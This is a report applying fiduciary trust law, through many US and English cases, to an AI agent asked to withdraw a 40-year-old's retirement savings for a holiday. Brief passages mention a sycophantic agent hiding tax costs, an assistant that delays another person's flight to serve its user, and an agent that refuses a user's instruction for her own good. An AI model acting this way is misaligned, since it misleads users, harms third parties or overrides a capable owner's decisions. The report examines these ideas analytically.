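# Balancing a user's present and future interests: fiduciary law and AI systems

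## The problem: one user whose interests conflict over time

Fiduciary law requires people who hold power over someone else's affairs, such as trustees, lawyers, doctors and investment advisers, to use that power for the other person's benefit. In trust law, one of its oldest branches, a trustee often manages a single fund for some people who draw on it now and others who will receive what remains, perhaps decades later, and owes duties to both groups. An AI system that acts for a user faces a similar problem when the user asks for something today that will leave them worse off later. In this case the present and future interests belong to one person, and it is an open question how far the trustee's duty can guide the system.

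This report uses one example throughout. A 40-year-old woman in the United States has given an AI agent (a system that can take actions as well as answer questions) access to her financial accounts. She tells it to withdraw $20,000 from her retirement savings for a holiday. If she left the money invested and it grew at an assumed 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $74,700 in today's money when she is 67 (20,000 × 1.05²⁷). At 3%, it would be worth about $44,400.

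### What the withdrawal costs

US tax rules make her request possible but expensive. If her savings were in her current employer's retirement plan, she probably could not withdraw them for this purpose. Such plans may pay out for hardship, but *Retirement topics*, from the US tax agency (IRS), limits this to "an immediate and heavy financial need" and generally excludes consumer purchases such as a boat or a television. According to the IRS's *IRA FAQs*, the owner of an individual retirement account (IRA), which she would hold in her own name, can withdraw money at any time without showing hardship. So suppose she has a traditional IRA, on which savers generally pay income tax when they withdraw the money.

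Before age 59½ she also owes an extra 10% tax. According to the IRS's *Topic no. 557, Additional tax on early distributions*, the tax is meant to "discourage the use of IRA distributions for purposes other than retirement". The exceptions include large medical bills, disability, higher education and up to $10,000 towards a first home, but not a holiday.

Suppose she is single and the whole $20,000 falls in the 22% band, which for 2026 covers taxable income from $50,400 to $105,700 (IRS, 2025). She then owes $4,400 in income tax and $2,000 in additional tax, and keeps $13,600 before any state tax. To have $20,000 to spend, she would need to withdraw about $29,400, which would otherwise have grown to about $109,800.

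The $74,700 overstates what she gives up, though, because she would also owe income tax on it at 67. At the same 22% rate she would keep about $58,200, so her real choice is between $13,600 now and $58,200 in 27 years. Those sums are worth the same to someone who discounts future money at about 5.5% a year, meaning that they value $100 today and $105.50 in a year equally. A sensible person could discount at that rate, so the figures alone do not make the holiday a mistake. She may also have a reason to go now that the figures leave out, such as a father who will be too ill to travel next year.

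The case goes slightly beyond what most large financial firms allow. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that users could link accounts at more than 12,000 institutions. ChatGPT can read their balances, transactions and investments but cannot change anything in the accounts. The announcement also said that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (October 2026) reports that some bank customers have gone further and given their logins to personal agents that the banks have never vetted.

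JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said in a single week that outside agents cannot move customers' money, the trade publication PYMNTS reported in *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Meta's agent, Muse, dozens of times a week. By contrast, the brokerage Robinhood lets customers switch off order-by-order approval so that an agent can trade alone from a separate account that they fund. The customers bear the loss if it trades badly, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026). Even an agent that could only fill in the withdrawal form and leave her to press the button would raise much the same question about what it should do or say first.

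### Three different conflicts

What the woman wants at 40 conflicts with her interests at 67 when she considers the withdrawal. Much of the writing on loyal AI concerns a different conflict, between the user and the company that built the system. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) give the example of a product search that favours whatever pays the software's designers best. They draw on the duty of loyalty, a fiduciary's duty to serve the other person's interests rather than the fiduciary's own or a third party's. They propose that designers remove such conflicts and that the system prominently disclose any that remain.

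That conflict could arise here. A developer that earned commission on travel bookings would profit if she went on holiday, and one that took a fee on invested assets would profit if she didn't. Either incentive would be a reason to distrust the agent's advice. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that an AI system could be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer, since it presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect. But even if the developer had neither incentive and the agent were perfectly loyal to her, it would still be unclear which of her interests should come first.

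Users can also conflict with each other. If the savings belonged to a couple, and the husband wanted to retire early, the agent would have two principals, a principal being a person for whom an agent acts. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, point out that designers then need some rule for combining what the principals want, and that the theory of voting offers little comfort. They cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: any rule that picks one winner from ranked ballots either lets a single voter dictate the result, or allows only two possible outcomes, or rewards some voters for misstating their preferences. (People who are not users at all raise yet another problem. Aguirre and colleagues take up an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant rescues its double-booked user from a dinner by delaying the other guest's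 plane.)

A husband and wife can both speak for themselves, but in the retirement case only the 40-year-old can give instructions, object to the agent's advice or cancel her subscription. Her 67-year-old self cannot yet state any preferences, and by the time she can complain, the money will be gone.

Common training methods may make this imbalance worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model towards responses that people rate highly. Raters usually judge a response soon after reading it, long before its consequences arrive. One risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. A sycophantic agent would tell the woman that she has earned her trip and leave out the $6,400 in tax.

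### Four things the agent could serve

An agent acting for this woman could aim to follow her instruction, satisfy her present preference, satisfy her later preference, or promote her welfare.

She asks to withdraw $20,000, but what she wants now seems to be a $20,000 holiday. Her instruction therefore differs from her present preference, even before anyone considers her old age. An agent that only followed the instruction would leave her $6,400 short, and she might not discover the full shortfall until she filed her tax return. Once she knew about the tax, she might prefer to use ordinary savings, wait a year or go somewhere cheaper. So some of the apparent conflict between her present and future interests is only missing information, which an agent can supply without favouring either.

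Her later preference is what she will want when she looks back on her choice or checks her balance. She could regret the choice, or she could equally be grateful for it if this turns out to have been the last trip with her father. She may also have more than one later preference, since she may feel differently at 45, at 67 and at 85.

Welfare is how well her life goes for her, whether or not she ever wants the things that would make it go better. It can differ from her later preferences because people adapt. At 67, she might have grown used to living on a smaller income and want nothing more, yet still be worse off than she could have been. She might also regret a holiday that did her a lot of good.

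Lawyers disagree about a similar choice. Benthall and Shekman describe two models of the duty of loyalty. Under the obedience model, a fiduciary follows the beneficiary's directions. Under the best-interests model, the fiduciary has more discretion but must use it to serve the beneficiary. Benthall and Shekman adopt the best-interests model for AI, arguing that instructions to a complex system never fully describe what it should do. Their example is an email provider that briefly keeps deleted messages in case the user deleted them by accident.

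The email example is easy because the user loses almost nothing by the precaution and would endorse it as soon as she noticed her slip. The woman who wants a holiday may not have made a slip. "Best interests" could also mean either what she will later prefer or what is good for her. The kinds of evidence that Benthall and Shekman discuss may not settle which is meant, because her past behaviour, her stated preferences and a direct measure of her well-being could each support a different answer about the $20,000.

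### Why trust law is a candidate guide

Two standard justifications for fiduciary duties fit the woman's position fairly well. The first is that she is vulnerable, because she has handed over power that the holder could misuse. The second, from economics, is that nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, so the law fills the gaps with general duties, including loyalty and care. The duty of care requires the fiduciary to act with competence and adequate information, which here would mean working out the tax before moving the money. Any such duty would bind the company that operates the agent, since Benthall and Shekman use "fiduciary AI" for a system that upholds duties its operator owes. Whether the law should impose such duties on AI developers generally is a separate dispute.

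Trust law's duty of impartiality addresses how to weigh a claim now against a claim later, which the duties of loyalty and care do not. In a trust, a person called the settlor gives property to a trustee to manage for the beneficiaries on terms the settlor sets. In a common arrangement, a widow receives the income for life and her children receive whatever is left when she dies. The widow does better if the trustee buys assets that pay out a lot now, while the children do better if the fund grows. The duty of impartiality requires the trustee to give due regard to their differing interests. The woman at 40 and the woman at 67 seem to be in much the same position as the widow and the children, since in both cases someone manages a single fund and is accountable to both an early claimant and a late one.

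Benthall and Shekman brought impartiality into AI design. They set out six steps for building or auditing a fiduciary system: establish its context, identify the principals, assess their interests, aggregate those interests, check the design for loyalty, and check it for care. Impartiality belongs to the aggregation step, which applies when a system has more than one principal. As they describe it, the duty of impartiality permits unequal treatment. Corporate directors, for example, may make decisions that affect classes of shareholders unequally, provided that neither self-interest nor favouritism drives the choice. They direct the fiduciary to the purpose of the relationship for guidance on how to balance the principals' interests.

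Benthall and Shekman address one person's preferences over time at a different step, assessment, and treat them mainly as a problem of measurement. In the model they use, a choice's value is its immediate reward plus β times the expected value of everything that follows, where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that is closer to 1 for more patient people. But no single β describes real people, because a day's delay bothers them more when it starts today than when it starts a year from now. Benthall and Shekman think that correcting such inconsistencies may be a proper job for a fiduciary adviser. They suggest that a system might learn what a person values by assuming one β, then base its recommendations on the same values with a higher β.

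In the retirement case, that adjustment could determine the agent's advice. Suppose the woman discounts at 8% a year, a β of about 0.93. The $58,200 she would keep at 67 is then worth about $7,300 to her today, so taking $13,600 for a holiday is clearly better. An agent that lowered her rate to 3%, without changing her tastes, would value the same future sum at about $26,200 and advise her to leave the account alone. Benthall and Shekman cite an argument that a data fiduciary may have a duty to be more patient than its principals, but they offer no measure of how much more.

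The duty of impartiality, which governs how a trustee weighs early and late claims, might supply that measure, or at least constrain the choice. Benthall and Shekman do not make this connection, however. They present impartiality as a duty toward several beneficiaries, and applying it to one person at two ages needs its own argument. The widow has no right to spend her children's share, and they can sue the trustee for letting her. The 40-year-old, by contrast, owns the whole account. She also funded it, which makes her the closest thing to a settlor here, and she now wants to change the terms.

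## How a trustee balances current and future beneficiaries

Most American states have put the duty of impartiality into statute, usually in the words of section 803 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that a national commission published in 2000. Maine's version, *Impartiality*, applies the duty to "investing, managing and distributing the trust property", so it covers much more than the choice of investments. For example, a trustee who puts off repairs to a rented house favours the widow over her children, because she receives the full rent and they inherit a house in disrepair.

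American courts also draw on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of trust law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Its section 79 includes the same duty and adds that when trustees consult or inform beneficiaries, they must do so in a way that fairly reflects the beneficiaries' different concerns. Halbach (1999), the Restatement's chief drafter, divided the duty in much the same way in *Significant Trends in the Trust Law of the United States*. The substantive part bars trustees from bringing their own favouritism into decisions about investments or payments, and the procedural part bars them from consulting the current beneficiary while leaving out the people who will take the remainder. A trustee who phoned the widow every month and never wrote to her children could breach the duty even if the portfolio was well balanced.

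English law has the same duty under a slightly different name. In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), Lord Justice Staughton of the Court of Appeal wrote that a trustee must act "impartially, or fairly", and saw no significant difference between the two.

### Why impartial treatment need not be equal

Lorman's *Trust Administration in Illinois*, a guide for practitioners, cites a comment on section 79 that calls it "overly simplistic, and therefore misleading" to equate impartiality with equality. One difficulty is that the interests differ in kind. The widow receives payments until she dies, and her children then receive a lump sum. A trustee who wanted to give each side the same number of dollars would have to know in advance when she would die.

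The settlor may not have wanted equal gifts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Impartiality* section requires trustees to treat beneficiaries "equitably in light of the purposes and terms of the trust", which include any sign that the settlor meant to favour someone. A settlor can allow or forbid the trustee to spend capital on the widow if her income runs short, or order the trustee to keep the family farm whatever it earns. If the document is less explicit, the trustee may still infer a preference. Halbach's example is that settlors often intend a surviving spouse to have priority over descendants.

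CALI's *Duty of Impartiality*, a chapter in a legal casebook, reprints the 1945 *Gillmore* case, in which a New Jersey court found that inference has limits. Frederick Hemsley had left about $3.1 million in trust. His widow, aged 87, and his daughter, aged 60, received the income, and the capital would go to his grandchildren, or to the children of any grandchild who died before receiving it. More than half the fund was in fully or partially tax-exempt bonds, which had risen in value. The trustee could add roughly $231,000 to the capital by selling them, but the replacement bonds would pay only 2%, and that interest would be taxable. According to the family's lawyers, the widow's after-tax income would drop by 58% and the daughter's by 46%.

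The trustee asked the court what to do. Every adult in the family opposed the sale. Only five great-grandchildren, all minors, stood to gain, so the court appointed a guardian and a lawyer to represent them. The will was little help, because Hemsley had written it before income taxes rose so high, and the judge refused to guess what he would have wanted. The judge ruled that the trustee had to consider "the overall picture", including the widow's tax bracket, and had no duty to sell.

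The judge also said that the experts would probably all have advised an individual who owned the bonds outright to sell them, depending on that person's tax bracket. The trustee had a harder decision because one set of people would receive the profit and another would lose income.

### Property that runs down or pays nothing

For much of their history, English courts managed this conflict with fixed rules. The best known comes from *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth* (1802). The Earl of Strafford had left the rest of his personal property (property other than land) to several people in succession. It included government annuities that would stop paying after a set number of years, so the first beneficiaries would receive the payments and later ones might get nothing. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, held that the trustees should sell such wasting assets and buy permanent government stock. He reasoned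 that someone who leaves a changing mass of property to people in succession presumably means all of them to benefit from it.

Suppose a trust holds an annuity that pays £100 a year for 20 years. If the widow lives that long, she collects £2,000 and the children get nothing. At an interest rate of 4%, the annuity is worth about £1,359 at the start. If the trustee sells it for that sum and reinvests at 4%, the widow receives about £54 a year and the children eventually receive the £1,359.

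A settlor could exclude the rule by making clear that the first beneficiary was to enjoy the property as it stood. In ICLR's law report *In Re Barratt; National Provincial Bank Ltd v Barratt*, a man left his wife everything he owned for her life, including furniture, a leasehold and company shares, and his intention excluded the rule.

*Re Earl of Chesterfield's Trusts* (1883) dealt with property that pays nothing for years and then produces a lump sum, such as a legacy that falls due only when somebody else dies. If the trustee treated the whole sum as capital, the widow would have no income to show for the wait. The court asked what smaller sum P, invested at the testator's death at a yearly rate r, would have grown into the sum S that arrived n years later:

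P(1 + r)ⁿ = S, so P = S ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Of the sum received, S, P goes to capital and the rest, S − P, goes to the income beneficiary. The court used a rate of 4%, compounded yearly, with a deduction for income tax. Leaving tax aside, £10,000 received after ten years splits into £6,756 for capital (10,000 ÷ 1.04¹⁰) and £3,244 for income. The split is very sensitive to the rate, and the income beneficiary's share would be £1,797 at 2% and £4,416 at 6%.

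Some American states used a similar formula with simple interest. In *Sturgis v. Stinson*, a Virginia case that CALI also reprints, a doctor left his widow all the income from his estate for life and the remainder to his children from an earlier marriage. About three quarters of the estate was a farm worth $1.5 million, which had never paid her more than $1,266 in a year, or 0.08% of its value. The children wanted to keep the farm. The state's highest court held that an executor holding such an unproductive asset normally has a duty to sell it within a reasonable time. It also held that the widow could claim part of the price as "delayed income", calculated at 5% a year. If the farm had sold for $1.5 million three years after the duty to sell arose, her share would have been about $196,000 (1,500,000 − 1,500,000 ÷ 1.15).

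Two judges dissented. They pointed out that the doctor knew what the farm earned, could have sold it himself, and chose to leave his wife "the income of my estate" with the farm included. They concluded that he meant the farm mainly for his children. The majority replied that the will never mentioned the farm and that neither he nor his parents had ever lived there. All the judges agreed that the settlor's intention decides the matter, but they disagreed about what the doctor had intended.

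England has largely abandoned these formulas. For trusts created since October 2013, the Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013 removes the rules in *Howe* and *Chesterfield* unless the settlor chooses to keep them. It also ends a requirement to divide income day by day when one beneficiary's interest stops and another's begins. The calculations were a nuisance and often involved small sums, and professionally drafted trusts usually excluded the rules already. Trustees of newer trusts still owe the general duty to act fairly, but must work out for themselves what it requires.

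### A trustee that let its buildings decline

Courts can enforce the general duty even without a formula, as the First Circuit did in *Dennis v. Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank* (1984). Alice Sullivan's will set up a trust in 1920. Its main assets were part-shares in three commercial buildings in downtown Providence, together worth more than $300,000. Her living descendants would share the income until 1991, and those alive then would receive the capital. The bank that acted as trustee sold the trust's interests in the buildings in 1945, 1970 and 1979, each time at or near the bottom of the market, for a total of $185,000. Meanwhile, it had paid out an average of more than $34,000 a year.

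Two great-grandchildren sued. By then their mother had died, so they were entitled to the current income as well as the remainder. The bank replied that the court was judging it with hindsight, since nobody in 1950 could have known how far downtown property would fall in value.

Judge Stephen Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, thought this might have been a good answer to a charge of imprudence. Every sale in 1950 had an optimistic buyer as well as a pessimistic seller, and a court could hardly expect the trustee to know which was right. But the trial court had found the bank unfair, which is a different failing. Breyer compared it to a trustee who overplants farmland for years, giving the current beneficiary large harvests but leaving the next one with ruined soil. That trustee can see who will lose without forecasting land prices. Similarly, the bank had collected high rents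 from ageing buildings without modernising them or setting money aside for their decline. Breyer wrote that "in a sense, the payments ate away the trust's capital."

The bank's conduct also counted against it. It did not appraise the buildings periodically or keep proper records, and it gave no accounts for 55 years. It routinely agreed when the income beneficiaries asked it to produce as much income as possible. The First Circuit accepted that the bank had faced real difficulties, including long leases from the 1920s and a shortage of good tenants in the Depression. But there was enough evidence that the bank should have noticed the problem by 1950 and acted, most obviously by selling the buildings.

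The trial court calculated compensation as if the bank had sold the two remaining interests in 1950. They were then worth about $290,000, and the bank eventually got $130,000 for them, so the loss was $160,000. To this the court added 4% a year for 32 years, made up of 3.6% for inflation and 0.4% for growth in real value:

$160,000 + ($160,000 × 0.04 × 32) ≈ $365,000

The appeal judges struck out the 0.4% because nobody had shown that a reinvested fund would have beaten inflation, which reduced the award to about $345,000. They acknowledged that the calculation had other mathematical problems but left them alone because the bank had not raised them. One problem is that the court used simple interest, when compounding 3.6% over 32 years would have turned the $160,000 into about $496,000. The method could give only a rough estimate of what fair treatment would have been worth.

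### A badly run trust and a failed claim

Georgina Nestle sued National Westminster Bank, the trustee of her grandfather's trust, alleging that it had invested badly and had favoured her father and uncle. Her complaint was much like that of the Sullivan great-grandchildren. Her grandfather William died in 1922 and left a trust worth about £50,000 after debts and tax. His widow received an annuity until 1960, his sons George and John drew income for life, and Georgina, John's only child, took the capital when John died in 1986. It came to £269,203. Prices had risen twentyfold since 1922, so the fund would have needed to be worth about £1 million to keep its value, and £2.6 million to match an index of British shares. A small part of the shortfall was capital that the trustee had paid out to the family.

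The bank had run the trust badly. It misread the clause that set out what it could buy, believing that its power to buy shares was much narrower than it was, and it never asked a lawyer. Until 1960 all the shares in the widow's annuity fund were in banks and insurance companies. Lord Justice Staughton counted only one voluntary change of investment between 1922 and 1959.

The allegation of favouritism was harder to judge. George moved to Tanganyika and later Malta, and John to Cyprus. Because they lived abroad, they could receive the interest on certain British government bonds free of UK income tax, and both pressed the bank to buy more of them. Lord Justice Dillon wrote that John "bullied the Bank continually". The bank sometimes agreed and sometimes refused, and the fund's holding of shares shrank. But the bonds were also exempt from tax when the sons died, which benefited Georgina. At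 John's death the bonds were worth £123,700, and taxable investments would have needed to be worth £259,953 to leave her with as much.

All three judges in the England and Wales Court of Appeal dismissed her claim. The bank's ignorance of its powers and its failure to review the investments were "symptoms of incompetence or idleness", in Staughton's words, but did not by themselves entitle her to compensation. She had to prove that these failings led the bank into decisions it should not have made, and that the trust lost money as a result. Dillon did not accept the share index as proof, because 21 of the 33 professionally run growth funds in the evidence had lagged it between 1974 and 1986, and nobody could say that all 21 managers were incompetent.

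The judges applied the same objective test to the bank's 1959 decision to reject its stockbrokers' advice to buy shares with the proceeds of the family house. The bank may have rejected the advice only because it misunderstood its powers. Dillon thought this did not matter, because more than 75% of the annuity fund was already in shares and a well-informed trustee could reasonably have accepted or rejected the advice.

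Staughton said a trustee may lean towards income if the income beneficiary is living in penury and the remainder beneficiary is rich, though it should first verify the facts. The bank had no reliable idea of what John was worth, and he turned out to be well off. A trustee may also consider how closely the beneficiaries are related. George was only Georgina's uncle, and she would have received nothing from his share if he had left a child. The sons' tax position was a proper factor too, but would rarely justify more than "a modest degree of preference" for income. Given the tax position, Staughton thought the bank's policy of holding about half the fund in shares was fair, though he would otherwise have wanted considerably more.

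### Why courts look at how the trustee decided

The two banks behaved similarly, but only one had to pay, partly because the evidence against them differed. The Rhode Island trust had shrunk even in cash terms, and the First Circuit was willing to assume that a fair trustee would have kept pace with inflation. The Nestle fund had grown fivefold in cash, and Staughton held that letting a fund lose real value is not in itself a breach, because this is sometimes unavoidable. The Rhode Island payments were also less fair. They benefited the income beneficiaries at the direct expense of those who came after them, while the Nestle sons' tax-free bonds had some benefit for both the sons and the later beneficiaries.

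Neither court could judge whether the trustee had found the right balance, because the law does not define one. Halbach notes that judges generally leave a trustee's discretion alone unless the trustee has abused it or misread the trust. The trustee's process is therefore important evidence. If a trustee has appraised the property, heard from both sides and written down its reasons, favouritism will be hard to prove, whichever side the decision benefited. A trustee that has done none of this may still win, as National Westminster did, but its defence then depends on someone finding good reasons for the decision afterwards.

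Gordon (2015), in *Trusting Trust*, compares a good trustee to a judge. People accept a judge's decision partly because of how the judge reached it, and Gordon argues that trustees would likewise have fewer quarrels with beneficiaries if they disclosed and explained their decisions. She acknowledges that the comparison is weak in one respect, because a judge must be independent of the parties, while trustees are often family members who stand to benefit themselves.

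### Investing first and dividing afterwards

The older law treated interest, dividends and rent as income and a rise in the value of an investment as capital. A trustee who wanted to give the widow more money therefore had to buy investments that paid high interest, even if shares would have made the whole fund larger. In the 1990s most American states began to require trustees to invest as a "prudent investor" would, considering the risk and return of the entire portfolio. This made the conflict worse, because a portfolio of growing shares could easily satisfy the new rule and still leave the widow with too little income.

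American law now gives trustees two ways to balance these interests. One is a power to adjust, which lets the trustee invest for the best total return and then move money between the income and capital accounts to make the result fair. *In re the Trusts Under the Will of Helyn W. Kline*, a recent decision of the highest court in Massachusetts, is an example. Kline's will gave her daughter, Denise Levy, the income from certain trusts and left the capital to Levy's sons. The trustee's investments had grown well, but in 2021 the income was only about 2% of the capital. The trustee could have bought higher-yielding assets, but he expected that to reduce long-term returns and trigger capital gains tax. Instead, he transferred some capital to income and paid Levy $90,000, or about 3.2% of the trusts' average value over three years. Those percentages imply that the trusts were worth roughly $2.8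 million and that the transfer added about $31,000 to Levy's payment.

One of the sons, Peter Judson, objected. The will allowed payments of capital to his mother only "under the most extraordinary circumstances", and he said she had around $1 million in investments and lived in a five-bedroom apartment. The court ruled against him. It held that the will restricted payments of capital but did not clearly forbid the trustee to reclassify capital as income, as the statute required for a prohibition. This is a fine distinction, since the extra money Levy received had been capital shortly before. The court also refused to second-guess the amount. The statute lists nine factors for trustees to consider where relevant, including the settlor's intent, the beneficiaries' circumstances, inflation and tax. The trustee decides how much weight to give each factor, short of an abuse of discretion.

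The Massachusetts statute follows a 1997 model law, under which the trustee must first conclude that the trust cannot be fair without an adjustment. Some states have instead adopted the Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act, a less strict model law from 2018 that lets trustees adjust if they decide that this will help them administer the trust impartially.

The 2018 Act also lets a trustee convert an ordinary trust into a unitrust after notifying the beneficiaries, who can object and take the matter to court. A unitrust pays the current beneficiary a fixed percentage of the fund's value each year, whatever the investments yield. It often uses the fund's average value over several years, so that one bad year on the stock market does not cut the payment too sharply. Since the widow's payments rise with the fund, she and her children want it to grow.

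Three hypothetical trusts each start with $1 million and run for 20 years. The first holds bonds that yield 5% and never grow. The second holds shares that return 7% a year, including 2% in dividends, and pays the widow only the dividends. The third holds the same shares and pays her 4% of the fund each year. With constant returns and no tax or fees, the results are as follows.

| Trust | Paid in year 1 | Paid in year 20 | Total paid to widow | Left for children |
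|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds at 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $1.00m | $1.00m |
| Shares, dividends only | $20,000 | $50,500 | $0.66m | $2.65m |
| Shares, 4% payout | $40,000 | $70,100 | $1.07m | $1.81m |

The fund grows by the return left after each payment. At 5% a year, $1 million grows to $2.65 million in 20 years ($1 million × 1.05²⁰), and at 3% it grows to $1.81 million ($1 million × 1.03²⁰). If the widow receives only dividends, she waits until the twentieth year for a payment as large as the bonds would have given her in the first year.

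The 4% payout appears better than the bonds for everyone, provided the widow lives long enough. Her yearly payment first exceeds the bond interest in year 9, but her total payments don't exceed the total bond interest until year 16. If she died after ten years, she would have received more from the bonds. She also bears more risk with the payout. If the shares lost 30% in the first year, her next payment would drop from $40,000 to $26,400 unless the trust based it on an average value.

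Inflation strengthens the case for the payout. If prices rose by 3% a year, the 4% trust's payments and capital would both keep their purchasing power. By the end, the bond trust's $1 million would buy what about $554,000 buys today, and its last payment to the widow would be worth about $27,700 in today's money.

### The choice that remains with the trustee

A unitrust solves the problem of which investments to buy, but someone still has to choose the percentage. US tax rules accept a state law that defines income as anything from 3% to 5% of the fund. With the same shares, a 3% payout would give the widow $0.89 million over 20 years and leave $2.19 million for the children. A 5% payout would give her $1.21 million and leave $1.49 million. Either choice could be proper, although the 5% payout would leave the children $700,000 less.

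Even if a trustee wanted to split the fund equally, the law would not determine the payout. Suppose "equal" means that the widow's payments and the children's eventual capital have the same value today, discounting both at the 7% that the shares earn. The right payout would then be about 7.2% if she lives for ten years, 3.6% if she lives for 20, and 2.4% if she lives for 30. The trustee would have to guess how long she will live, and the duty does not require the trustee to aim for equal value.

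Trustees have reasons of their own to pay the widow less. CALI points out that if she successfully complains of receiving too little, the trustee can usually make up the difference from the fund. If the children successfully complain that she received too much, the money is gone, and the trustee may have to repay it personally. A cautious trustee may therefore hold back more than fairness requires. CALI also suggests that trustees sometimes keep money in reserve because the widow may need more as she gets older. This protects her later interests, although the trustee is supposed to be balancing her interests against the children's.

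*Chesterfield* came closest to fixing a single weight between present and future interests, but its 4% was an allowance for what the money could have earned in the meantime, not a measure of how impatient the widow was or should have been. So the duty of impartiality does not settle how much more patient than its user an adviser should be, a question Benthall and Shekman left open. The law rules out some extremes, such as letting the current beneficiary consume the capital or depriving her of income to enlarge it. Within those limits, the trustee must strike a balance that it can defend based on the facts and what the settlor wanted.

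## Whether one person can be treated as two beneficiaries

A trustee who refuses to let the widow spend the capital is protecting her children, but an agent that refused to withdraw the 40-year-old's $20,000 would be protecting only the woman herself. The trustee's duty therefore seems a poor guide for the agent, unless the woman at 67 is in some sense a separate person with claims of her own.

### Consent, terms and a later self who does not yet exist

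Consent works differently in the two cases. The Maine Legislature's version of section 1009 of the Uniform Trust Code, *Beneficiary's consent, release or ratification*, protects a trustee from a beneficiary who agreed to a breach of trust, released the trustee from liability or approved the transaction afterwards. The protection applies only against that beneficiary. If the widow persuades the trustee to hand her half the capital, she cannot complain later, but her children can.

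If the same rule governed the company that runs the woman's agent, she would usually have no claim at 67, because in law she is the person who told the agent to go ahead. Section 1009 makes exceptions where the trustee obtained consent by improper conduct, or where the beneficiary did not know her rights or the material facts. West Virginia's version also requires that she had the mental capacity to consent. So she could still sue at 67 if the agent hid the $6,400 in tax, or talked her into the trip because its developer earned commission on flights, but not if it told her everything and she went anyway.

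She is also the only settlor. The closest thing to an outside settlor is Congress, which lets her postpone income tax on the savings so that she will have something to retire on. But Congress penalizes early withdrawals without forbidding them, which leaves the decision to her.

The two cases also differ because the woman's choice helps shape the person who will judge it, whereas the widow's children will be much the same people whether the trustee buys bonds or shares. If she takes a last trip with her father, she might come to care more about travel and family and less about money, and at 67 be glad that she went. If she stays at home, she might become a careful saver and at 67 think the trip would have been foolish. An agent that asks which option her later self would prefer may therefore get a different answer depending on which option it assumes she takes.

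### An owner who can take the whole fund

Trust law's rule for a sole beneficiary comes from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841). A man had left East India Company stock in trust for a child, with instructions that the trustees let the income build up and hand over everything when the child turned 25. At 21, then the age of majority, the beneficiary asked for the whole fund, and the court held that he did not have to wait.

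Lawyers have since read the decision broadly. *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications* (Wilde, 2023) sets out the usual English view that an adult of sound mind who is entitled to the whole benefit of a trust can end it and take the property. Several beneficiaries can do the same if they are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to the whole benefit, and agree unanimously. The settlor cannot prevent this simply by forbidding it in the trust's terms. In *Re Bowes* (1896), a will left £5,000 to plant trees for shelter on an estate. The estate's owners thought this a bad way to spend the money and asked for the cash, and the judge let them have it.

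The usual justification is that the property belongs to the beneficiary, and that a gift the giver still controls is hardly a gift. Lord Langdale, who decided *Saunders*, later gave a more practical reason. The young man could have sold his interest or borrowed against it on his 21st birthday, so making him wait would only have left him with disadvantageous ways to raise money. Similarly, if the woman's agent refused, she could make the withdrawal herself or put the holiday on a credit card, at a far higher interest rate than her savings earn.

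Some lawyers criticise the rule. In 1895 the House of Lords treated it as too well settled to question, without finding a clear basis for it. Wilde reports the legal historian John Langbein's argument that it has no rational justification, and himself argues that courts have some discretion to refuse to apply it. Anthony Grant, in *Saunders v Vautier is bad law and should be repealed*, objects to New Zealand putting broadly the same rule into its Trusts Act 2019. He points out that the rule lets adult beneficiaries ignore settlors' purposes, which the rest of the Act is meant to carry out.

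American courts have mostly sided with the critics. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a father left his son money in trust, to be paid in instalments at ages 21, 25 and 30. The son asked for the rest early, but the highest court in Massachusetts made him wait because his father had been free to set that condition. Many states still stop beneficiaries from ending a trust if doing so would defeat a material purpose of the person who created it.

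But even the American rule would not stop the woman. It protects the settlor's wishes, and the Uniform Trust Code lets a settlor and all the beneficiaries end a trust together, whatever its original purpose. She fills both roles. (The comparison is closer than it looks: US tax law defines an IRA as a trust, or a custodial account that counts as one, for the exclusive benefit of its owner and whoever inherits from her.)

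This conclusion depends on counting her as one beneficiary. If her 67-year-old self were a second beneficiary, the 40-year-old would need that self's agreement to end the trust, and could not yet get it. English courts can deal with a similar problem under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, which lets them approve a change on behalf of children and people who cannot yet be identified. No court can do this for the future self of a capable adult, because the law treats her as the same person throughout. Some philosophers think this leaves out something important.

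### Equal concern for every part of a life

The traditional view in philosophy is that a rational person cares equally about all of her future. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called this "equal and impartial concern for all parts of one's conscious life". Parfit quotes the passage in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) before arguing against it. Sidgwick allowed for uncertainty, so on his view the woman may give less weight to a pension because she might not live to collect it, but not merely because it is 27 years away.

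Nagel (1970), in *The possibility of altruism*, defended a similar view by arguing that the present is only one time among others. If she will need money at 67, that need gives her a reason to keep the money now, even if she has no desire to. Nagel used this as a model for concern about other people. In the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's summary, each of us is one person among others "who are equally real". But Nagel compares two kinds of reason, and his argument about prudence works because the later interests are the woman's own, so the parallel does not by itself justify applying the trustee's duty to a single life.

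Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, agreed with Sidgwick about individuals but thought that trade-offs between people need a different justification. Someone who has a painful operation to improve their health gets the benefit themselves, but when a trustee cuts the widow's income so that her children inherit more, she gets nothing in return. Rawls objected that utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total benefit, applies the reasoning of the first case to the second and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

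He drew the same distinction when he discussed discounting. A person who prefers a smaller good now to a larger one later, only because it comes sooner, is irrational, because she fails to see all moments as parts of one life. A generation that does this, however, is unjust, because it uses its place in time to favour itself. On this view, the 40-year-old who empties her account might be foolish, but she does not wrong anybody.

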